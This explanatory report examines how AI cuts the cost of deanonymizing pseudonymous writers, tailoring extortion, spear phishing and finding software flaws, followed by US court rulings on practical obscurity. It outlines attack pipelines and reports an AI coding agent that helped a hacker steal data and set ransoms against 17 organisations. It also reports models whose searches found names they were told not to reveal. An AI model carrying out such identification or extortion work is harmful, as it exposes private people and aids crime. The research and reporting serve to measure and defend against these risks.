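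These results did little harm to people with pseudonymous accounts. The Netflix method compared tables of films, ratings and dates, whereas a Reddit account consists of jokes, complaints and advice. An investigator could identify the writer by reading the whole account, but this took so long that investigators did it only for high-value targets. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that removing names protected people because identifying them was costly, not impossible. Pseudonyms gave people the same kind of protection, which is known as practical obscurity.

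### Inferring facts about a writer

Language models first removed the need for a human to read through posts for personal details. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

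GPT-4's first guess matched about 85% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of. The researchers had the easier task, since they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and took 1/240 of the time, which would cut 112 hours of labelling to 28 minutes.

Because the human labels served as the correct answers, the models could at best agree with people. GPT-4 was nearly as accurate as a careful reader, which is hardly alarming by itself, but the other two figures showed the danger. Knowing that somebody is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne doesn't give her name. Someone might find it by combining those attributes with public records, but the study did not take that step.

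### From facts to names

Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, automated the last step in February 2026. They needed pseudonymous accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and web addresses from the summary. They then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person from the summary.

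The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess 86 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, which works out to roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

The team also tried the agent on interviews Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which had been partly redacted to hide the scientists' identities. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research and named 11. There was no answer key, so the researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be correct. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something about the scientist the agent had named. The nine make up 27% of the interviews attempted and 7% of all 125.

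Web searches are hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how much the search engine contributed to the result. For larger experiments, the researchers therefore built a pipeline that matches one collection of profiles against another in four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. First, a language model reads a person's posts and writes a short description of details such as work, places and interests. The system then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the closest candidates from the other collection. A more capable model compares these candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each proposed match a confidence score so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

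In the main test, the pipeline started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, then measured recall, the share of the 987 people whom the pipeline found. A version of the Netflix method adapted to professional details found 0.1%. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised that to 45.1%. The 45.1% figure is only approximate, since the paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33% at the same 99% precision with the full 89,000 accounts.

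People who had written more were easier to identify. In another experiment, the team split the activity of Reddit users who discussed films into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, the pipeline matched the accounts of 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

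### Easy targets and large crowds

People who link to their CV on a forum aren't trying to hide, so they probably also talk freely about their employers, and those remarks remain after the link is removed. Lermen and colleagues say that the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and readers raised the same objection when the team posted a summary on the forum LessWrong. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show how likely a random Reddit user is to be identified.

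The researchers expect their precision to hold up better than their recall. They argue that a well-calibrated attacker given a vaguer profile should decline to guess rather than make more mistakes. But later evidence suggests that precision also depends on the target. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people and had AI agents work out whom each one described. When an agent was highly confident, it was right 90% of the time about professors but only 48% of the time about actors. Professors have web pages that list their positions and publications, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

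Identification gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only gradually. At 90% precision, the pipeline found 68.3% of the LinkedIn users among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers that share by about nine percentage points. If this trend continued, the pipeline would find around 45% with a million accounts and 27% with 100 million, though nobody has run the attack on pools that large.

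Most of the tests also assume that everyone the attacker looks for is somewhere in the pool, which a real attacker often can't know. To measure the effect, the team added 5,000 Reddit accounts without a match and calculated what would happen as matches became rarer. They estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find about 9% of the matchable accounts at 90% precision. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the attacker would end up with about nine correct names and one wrong one.

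This estimate is weakly supported, because 5,000 accounts are far too few to measure a rate of one wrong name per million. A single false match among them would have implied 200 wrong names per million and a precision of about 4%, so the attack can't have made any at the chosen threshold. But even with no false matches in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could be up to about one in 1,700 at 95% confidence, which would mean about 600 wrong names per million accounts alongside the nine correct ones. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that results in this range are highly variable. The experiment therefore can't show whether someone who searches a whole platform for a few people would get a reliable list or a nearly worthless one.

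### Later tests in 2026

Other teams have since confirmed that general-purpose models can do this without custom software. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack by giving agents a pool of 1,000 users and plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. When the agent had only two of a person's ratings, with some noise added, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

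They also tested an agent with web access on search histories that AOL released in 2006, which journalists had once used to identify a user. The agent identified 10 people from 40 histories. The researchers had chosen those 40 because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general. An organisation could also identify people without intending to. In a separate set of 20 constructed cases, Claude 4.5 linked records to the correct person in 16, even though its instructions described an ordinary analysis and didn't ask it to identify anyone.

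Wen and Li tested 15 configurations of different models. The five best identified 47% to 48% of the 822 artificial interviews, averaging between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes per interview. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them. Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, which cover other professions besides science. After repeated runs to remove unstable guesses, 43 matches (3.4%) remained, again with no answer key to check them against.

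The most careful test of real data gave a much lower rate. European law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, chose 98,501 real people, mostly from the programmes of conferences and sports events, and tried to find their searches in a sample of this data. Google's staff checked the proposed matches. The team found searches by about 93 of its targets (0.094%), at an average of three hours and €105 each.

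Anonymisation evidently can work when somebody designs it with attackers in mind, which nobody does for forum posts. The team called the risk of identification insignificant because the rate, 0.094%, was below its preset limit of 0.47%. It also said the €105 cost was too low to deter anyone. But a limit on the rate allows any number of victims if the dataset is large enough. If the same rate applied to 10 million people, an attacker with about €1 million could identify 9,400 of them.

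### What a comparison with investigators would report

Lermen and colleagues write that their models use the same signals "that a skilled investigator would recognize", and that the difference is the cost. They say the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but no human investigators took part in their tests. An evaluator who wanted a human baseline would have to recruit investigators.

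Suppose the evaluator gives the 338 Hacker News profiles to professional investigators, who identify 250 people and name the wrong person 15 times. (The investigators' results are invented.) The agent did slightly worse, with 226 correct and 25 wrong. The evaluator reports that the system has not reached expert level and does not make an expert more accurate, so the uplift is about 1. The report would be true, and a company might reasonably find it reassuring.

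The report would leave out how many people anyone would try to identify. Imagine a firm with 500 anonymous reviews from its own employees on a job site. An investigator who charges $60 an hour and needs four hours per review would cost $240 per name, or $120,000 for all 500. The firm might pay to identify one reviewer who gave away a trade secret. With an agent that costs $4 per review, it can try all 500 for $2,000. If the agent names the wrong person as often as it did on Hacker News, about 37 employees will come under suspicion for something a colleague wrote. The investigator's error rate hardly matters, because the firm would have hired the investigator for only one review.

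The comparison would also fail to capture who does the searching, because the trouble and expense of hiring an investigator put off most jealous ex-partners and bored colleagues. One reader of the LessWrong post *large scale online deanonymization with llms* already took precautions that would defeat an ordinary person but not an angry crowd on Twitter, where somebody would eventually spot a connection. The reader wrote that language models give any nosy individual such a crowd's ability to find these connections.

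d'Entremont and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the probability that it succeeds. Like an uplift study, a comparison with investigators covers only the second factor, while the fall in price mainly affects the first.

An evaluator could measure price as well as accuracy, as Staab and colleagues did. However, the number of attempts also depends on how many people would pay $4 but not $240 to learn a stranger's name, which none of these experiments measured.

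### Whether an old risk can be new

A sceptic could reply that this risk is not new, because anyone determined enough could already identify a pseudonymous poster, and AI has only made that weakness obvious. For some people this is right. The cost of labour never gave much protection to a dissident whose government employs full-time investigators, or to a whistleblower who has embarrassed a rich company. AI may speed up the search for them, but somebody would have searched anyway.

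Most people have no such enemy. Nobody would have spent $240 to find out who asked a forum about a rash or complained about a mother-in-law, so these writers were almost completely protected, even though a skilled investigator could have identified any of them in 2015. If someone now identifies them for $4, they suffer a harm that would not otherwise have happened. A system that is no more skilled than an investigator can therefore cause new harm by costing less. OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which takes scale and cost into account, allows for this.

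The harm to each person also goes beyond the disclosure of a name, because one match exposes years of writing. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history is tied to a named person, its queries about health, debts, lawsuits and family crises become part of that person's biography. Lermen and colleagues add that people who fear being identified may stop speaking freely, which would affect even writers whom nobody ever looks up. But the low price would also help victims of anonymous harassment who could never have afforded an investigator.

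Lermen and colleagues described their attack publicly but withheld their code and data. They justified publishing by arguing that the marginal risk was small, since any moderately sophisticated attacker could already do the same with available models. They withheld the code and data on the grounds that releasing the code would make it trivial to attack accounts that really are anonymous. Together, these decisions make sense only if the effort an attack requires affects how many people carry it out, even when the ability already exists.

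### What platforms and AI companies can do

The team follows the same logic in advising platforms to limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures make it expensive to collect the accounts. They don't make a writer harder to recognise, so a test on 338 profiles would give the same result with or without them.

AI companies have fewer options. They can train models to refuse, but the attack consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are among the most common things people ask models to do. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google refused between 0% and about 11% of their requests, and informed the companies before publishing. Wen and Li directly instructed models not to identify anyone, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 22% on a sample of interviews that at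 least one model had previously solved. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Masking names and places in the interviews was even less effective, as at least one model still succeeded on 85% of them.

Wen and Li conclude that developers should explicitly test for re-identification before they release a model. A useful test would need to record accuracy on a fixed set of profiles, the cost per correct name, and the number of wrong names in a large pool.

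### Naming an author from one text

By November 2026, lower cost was only part of the explanation. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) describes models that were given a single text and simply asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's style. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that the organisers of a 2020 machine learning conference had never made public.

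A close colleague might recognise a reviewer's pet complaints, but no investigator could put names to thousands of strangers' reviews without looking anything up. Comparing AI with humans would finally give cause for alarm here, but nine months earlier Lermen and colleagues had already shown that a cheaper version of an existing human skill was enough to identify people.

The new ability is uneven because it depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The figure was 31% for recent Reddit comments in general, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026). People who write little are still protected mainly by the cost of searching for them. Prolific writers can roughly estimate their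 exposure by asking a model how familiar it is with them, since Iyyer found that the answer predicts whether the model can recognise their work.

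## Tailored extortion and attacks on little-used software

A firm might pay to identify one anonymous reviewer but not 500, because the labour would cost more than the names are worth. Criminals who attack computers for money make the same calculation about their victims, which has protected most people.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe attackers as choosing between depth and breadth. An attacker can spend a lot of effort on one rich target, such as a bank, or aim the same crude attack at millions of people and make a little from some of them. Ransomware, which locks the files on a computer until the owner pays, is the typical broad attack. It works on many people because almost everyone wants their files back, but it ignores everything particular about the victim. The computer might hold proof of an affair that the owner would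 pay far more to keep quiet. A criminal would have to read the files to find out, and that was never worth the labour with a million infected computers.

Ordinary people were therefore unlikely to face a skilled attacker who had studied them. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would let attackers target many people or systems while tailoring the attack to each one.

### When a small program becomes worth attacking

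The paper uses a simple model of a criminal's profit. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw in a program, and its value to the attacker is:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Much of the work of attacking a program is the same whether it has a thousand users or a million, because an attacker has to understand the program before finding a flaw in it. Popular programs are better protected, so one with 10 million users may take much more work to break than one with 10,000, but it won't take a thousand times more.

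Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that an attacker makes an average of $5 from each person affected. A flaw in a popular program affects a million people and costs $200,000 to find and exploit, so the attack makes a profit of $4.8 million. A flaw in an obscure program affects 2,000 people and costs $20,000. That attack would bring in only $10,000, a loss of $10,000, so nobody attempts it, however badly protected the program is. If AI cuts the cost from $20,000 to $500, the same attack makes a profit of $9,500.

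A human gang might still ignore an obscure program, since it could earn 500 times as much by spending its time on the popular one. But a gang that uses software can attack the popular program and 300 obscure ones, earning another $2.85 million from the obscure ones.

Labour costs also limit the profit per exploit. Suppose an hour spent reading a victim's files would raise the average takings from $5 to $25. If the hour costs $50, reading the files loses money. If an AI model reads them for $1, the attacker clears $24 per victim, and the attack on the obscure program makes $47,500. Such attacks then begin where there were none before, an increase that cyber-risk models don't capture if they calculate new attacks as a fraction of existing ones.

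Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could find flaws that nobody had looked for, using 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, read the code of all 200 for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged this too expensive for criminals. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a similar kind of flaw, so one that affected a few hundred people could hardly have been worth $90.

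### Searching the Enron emails

To test whether a model can find what a particular victim would pay to hide, researchers need someone's private files. The team used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. These emails have been public for over twenty years.

The first search was for passwords. An older tool, of the kind companies use to prevent leaks of confidential data, searched all the emails for $1.50. It found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The cheapest language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what they flagged was correct. By the paper's calculation, the more expensive search pays for itself if a password is worth more than about 40 cents and checking the results costs nothing. People emailed each other passwords more freely in 2002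 than they do now, so a modern mailbox would yield fewer.

Older tools could find passwords and card numbers because these have recognisable forms, but an affair has none. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails in turn and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. It correctly reported that one man exchanged messages about groceries with his wife and was secretly seeing a coworker. Nobody had read the emails to help the model or told it to look for an affair in that mailbox.

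This search was much more expensive than the one for passwords. Only the stronger model could do it reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, perhaps $20 or $30 per mailbox. Few criminals would have spent that on people chosen at random. But the price of a given level of ability was falling quickly. GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 did at launch, and was better at finding the passwords. A similar fall would cut the cost of the harder search to 20 or 30 cents per mailbox.

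Models could already search audio cheaply. The team ran another model over 680 recordings of Enron's business calls, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which the speakers seemed to be inventing a reason to shut down a power plant. At that rate, the insurer with fifteen years of recorded calls could search them for about 65 cents per hour of audio.

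### Why errors cost an attacker so little

Carlini and colleagues point out that language models' tendency to make things up, a reason for caution in most serious uses, hardly matters to a criminal. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the profit.

In the invented example, the attacker could tolerate a much less accurate model. Suppose it costs $500 to examine each obscure program, and the model finds a real flaw in only one of every ten. A real flaw then costs $5,000 to find, and exploiting it still makes $5,000. A fraud agency that was wrong nine times out of ten would be accusing innocent people, who could complain, sue or go to the newspapers. The attacker faces no such response when the model reports a flaw that isn't there.

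Another experiment in the paper shows that price can be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. A model looked through a million images from the web and flagged 210 as containing sensitive financial information, of which 12 did. Although only 6% of the flagged images were correct, a person can check all 210 in a few minutes. But processing a million images at about a cent each cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each correctly flagged image.

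The argument assumes that failures matter little, which isn't always true. Someone with expertise had to check the 54 reports about browser extensions, although the researchers expected models to take over that work. A failed attempt can also expose the attacker, so errors matter more in attacks that depend on staying hidden. For example, when a criminal uses a hijacked account to write to the owner's friends, one suspicious friend can warn the owner.

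### From weaker than experts to a flood of flaws

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described models as less capable than human experts at discovering and exploiting flaws, and not yet good at finding new ones in popular software. They argued that models could still do damage through mediocre work on targets that no expert would have worked on.

That description of the models is out of date. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OpenAI's Astra finds vulnerabilities even in well-defended systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that over 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

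A weak model is most useful to criminals for attacking badly protected programs, many of which have few users. The prediction changes as models improve, because a strong model can also attack popular programs, which still offer the most victims per flaw. The big alarms of autumn 2026 were about the programming languages PHP and Java, not browser extensions with 800 users. Popular software can also be neglected. PHP powers nearly 70% of websites, yet Quintin (2026) notes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that it depends on a small number of volunteers to maintain it in their free time.

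So far there is little sign of a matching rise in break-ins. Hendrix and Faler report that the security firm Dataminr questions whether the feared wave of breaches is arriving. But attacks on obscure programs would be the last to show up in such assessments, because few people study those programs and their users may never learn how a criminal got in.

### Extortion with a model's help

The prediction about extortion came true sooner. In August 2025, three months after the paper, Anthropic announced that a hacker had used its coding tool in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

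The hacker had Claude analyse each victim's financial data to work out a suitable ransom, and let it decide which data to steal. The Hacker News (2025) adds that Claude sorted the stolen data by how it could be used to make money, and extracted thousands of records containing people's addresses and financial details. The demands were tailored to the victims, as the paper had predicted.

The case is weaker evidence for the other half of the prediction, that criminals would tailor attacks on people who had never been worth the effort. An organisation that can pay $75,000 was already worth a gang's time, and a gang member with some knowledge of accounting could have set the ransom. The case does show how much of the work one person could hand to a model, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) accordingly presents the campaign as a way of scaling up extortion. The individual records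 are more worrying for ordinary people, since somebody could also use a model to go through those one by one. Anthropic could see this campaign only because the hacker used its service and not an open-weight model.

### Phishing trials

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the message for one particular person. According to the security company Barracuda Networks, spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Tailoring evidently works very well, but until recently it took too much labour to do often.

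Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared AI with human experts on this task. They recruited 101 people, mostly at universities, who thought they had signed up for marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself each got 54%, and AI emails that a person could correct got 56%. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same figures.

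The tie is inexact because each group had about 25 people, so a true rate could easily lie 15 points above or below the measured one. The experts had also written a single email to suit the whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do by hand what the AI did for about four cents.

Taken at face value, the result is an uplift of 1 per email. But a person working by hand can cover 14 targets in an eight-hour day, while $100 buys 2,500 AI emails. By the paper's estimate, automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable when there are many targets.

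A far larger trial makes the same point with an AI that was clearly worse than a person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with the security office of a German university and sent test emails to some 7,700 employees. The results were:

| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by a human expert | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
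| Personal, by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, by a human | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |

The AI got 330 people to click and the expert got 24, even though the uplift here is only about 0.4, meaning the expert did better email for email. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and would have needed about 160 hours to reach 330 clicks. The whole AI campaign cost around $150.

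The rates may not apply elsewhere. The emails bypassed the university's spam filter, which would have stopped some real phishing emails, but the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. One expert wrote all 100 of the human-written emails. The team used modest open models that it could run itself, so a criminal with better models might exceed 10%. The trial also measured clicks rather than thefts, and a click led to a page of advice about phishing.

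The AI emails worked best on people with little or a moderate amount of information about them online. Around 12% of these people clicked, while those with the fullest public profiles clicked significantly less often. A human attacker with seven minutes to spend would more likely have targeted somebody prominent. Older people are also vulnerable, and skilled attackers likewise had little reason to study them individually. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails succeeded against 11% of 108 older volunteers.

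Models can also help to catch phishing, but the defender needs accuracy much more than the attacker does. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it caught 97% of the phishing with no false alarms. However, only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 15%. A filter checks every incoming message, and most are genuine. At that rate, an office that received 10,000 genuine emails a day would lose 1,500 of them.

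### Auditing code that nobody had audited

Well-meaning researchers had neglected obscure software for much the same reasons that criminals had. A big company may pay tens of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, while a small project often has nobody to receive one. When reading code takes little time or money, people who want to fix flaws can look for them too.

The largest public test is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Industry and open-source partners use the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the flaw doesn't appear in Anthropic's public record.

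That record lists far more discoveries than repairs. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and objected that Anthropic withheld the details.

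By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the project since April, compares this total with the 217 that Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed, and calls the result a staggering failure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 flaws, and they couldn't fix the ones they hadn't heard about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later and higher count of 629 confirmed patches for those 5,087 vulnerabilities, which were spread over 680 projects.

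If the higher count is right, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12% between May and November, but the number without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

### Why fixing is slower than finding

A person has to look at each finding before anyone can act on it. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand, and it named this step as the bottleneck. Findings then go to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

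Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. The slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe two floods of reports. In the first, AI-written reports were confident nonsense about functions that didn't exist, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The later reports were mostly good, but there were also many of them. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix, but each report takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. The improvement in accuracy therefore didn't relieve the volunteers who assess them.

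Criminals can discard a bad lead for a few cents, but a maintainer who ignores a report may miss a serious vulnerability. Error rates therefore matter again, and they depend heavily on what the model is searching. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the Glasswing candidates they examined. Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner sends findings straight to projects that sign up, without human review. VulnCheck counted 34 such reports for curl, of which the maintainers had assessed 25. They confirmed six (24%) as minor vulnerabilities and rejected the other 19, though some of those may still be ordinary bugs. Curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so few real vulnerabilities remain to be found, and this low base rate reduces precision, as it did with the fraud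 agency's unselected files.

AI can write repairs too, but less dependably. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), a security researcher discusses a study he co-wrote on how often such patches work, and the title summarizes the result. Hurried repairs are also risky. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which Hendrix and Faler take as a sign that the rush to patch was causing failures. They also cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who saw signs that the number of patches had peaked.

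Most of the flaws had sat harmlessly in the code for years, so one could ask whether the auditing was worth starting. Only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. That low number can't show that attackers would have left the flaws alone, because we would also expect it if defenders found them first.

Doing nothing has also become riskier. Software companies used to give each other 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, assuming that nobody else was likely to find it first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) abandons that assumption because different models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, it cuts the period for serious flaws to 30 days. If defenders now decide not to examine their code, criminals with a similar model can still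 do so.

For popular software, this is a strong argument for auditing even when repairs lag behind. Obscure software may have nobody to make the repairs. Anthropic's scans concentrate on important projects, so the 200 browser extensions are a better guide to obscure software. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers about each flaw they had confirmed. Only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the flaw.

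## Laws and courts that treat the difficulty of surveillance as a protection

Studying ordinary people used to take too much work for criminals, and watching them took too much work for the police. As technology removes that obstacle, judges in the United States and Germany have had to decide whether the law should provide the protection it gave. In several rulings, they compared a new technique with what the police would have done without it, which was usually nothing.

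### Public facts that nobody would have collected

The US Supreme Court first protected practical obscurity in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist and a press association had asked the FBI for its file on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets, which summarise arrests and convictions, on more than 24 million people. Most of these arrests and convictions were already on public record somewhere, so the journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

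The Court disagreed. Without the FBI's help, someone who wanted the same facts would have had to search courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. The justices held that this difficulty gave Medico a privacy interest in the summary, even if he had none in the individual entries.

Comparing the FBI's computer with a human baseline would have shown no difference here, because a patient researcher would have produced the same list. The justices cared that hardly anyone would have gone to the trouble. But they were interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, not the Constitution, so their decision limited what the government had to release and did not settle what the police could look up for themselves.

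### Four weeks in five cars

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge. Five of them reached that conclusion because officers had physically interfered with the car.

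Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three other justices, gave a different reason. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important case could have justified the expense. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody would do it to them. Alito thought brief tracking on public roads was still acceptable. He didn't set an exact limit, but said the police had passed it before the four weeks were up.

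Alito also gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and added running costs, such as fuel and the fees that phone companies charged the police in 2009. Secretly following a car takes five vehicles, so that one can keep up whichever way the suspect turns. A beeper is an older radio device that officers must track from a nearby car.

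| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

They propose that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that it is easy to apply and fits the Court's earlier decisions. In 1983 the Court allowed the police to track a car on public roads with a beeper, which costs about 40% as much as following it with five cars. Over four weeks, tracking with a GPS device costs about 1/300 as much as with a beeper.

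Bankston and Soltani also show that the cost of following cars in person limited how many the FBI could track. At the time of the Jones ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Secretly following that many cars with agents instead of trackers would have taken 15,000 agents on duty around the clock, more than the 13,785 the FBI had in total.

The rule is less objective than it looks, because someone has to choose which older technique to compare against. By the essay's method, twelve hours of GPS tracking costs about a sixth as much as a beeper and a fourteenth as much as five cars, so it would be a search when compared with the cars but not with the beeper. Bankston and Soltani consider the previous generation of technology the most relevant comparison. But if three inventions in a row each cut the cost to a fifth, none would trigger the rule, even though surveillance would end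 up costing 1/125 as much. AI developers have the same problem if they compare each model only with the last one.

The figures also leave out the cost of analyzing locations once they are collected. AI often lowers the cost of analysis rather than collection, as it did for the insurer with its recorded calls. Bankston and Soltani leave data mining to later work, but their rule, if extended, would cover much of it, including the profiling of Reddit users, which Staab and colleagues estimated to be a hundred times cheaper with AI. Even the extended rule would not protect the insurer's customers, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government.

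### From seven days to two hours

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied Alito's reasoning to phone records. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records on a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The records showed which phone masts his phone had connected to, on average 101 times a day, and helped place him at the robberies.

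The government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business such as a bank. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply it. The Court reasoned that people can hardly avoid producing phone records and that the records cover everyone, including people nobody suspects. The records also show where someone went last month, which a detective who begins following that person today cannot find out. They therefore gave police a new ability as well as making an old method cheaper.

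The Court left open whether the police could look at less than a week of data without a warrant. It answered that question on 29 June 2026, in a case that began in May 2019, when an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone beforehand, but the police couldn't identify him.

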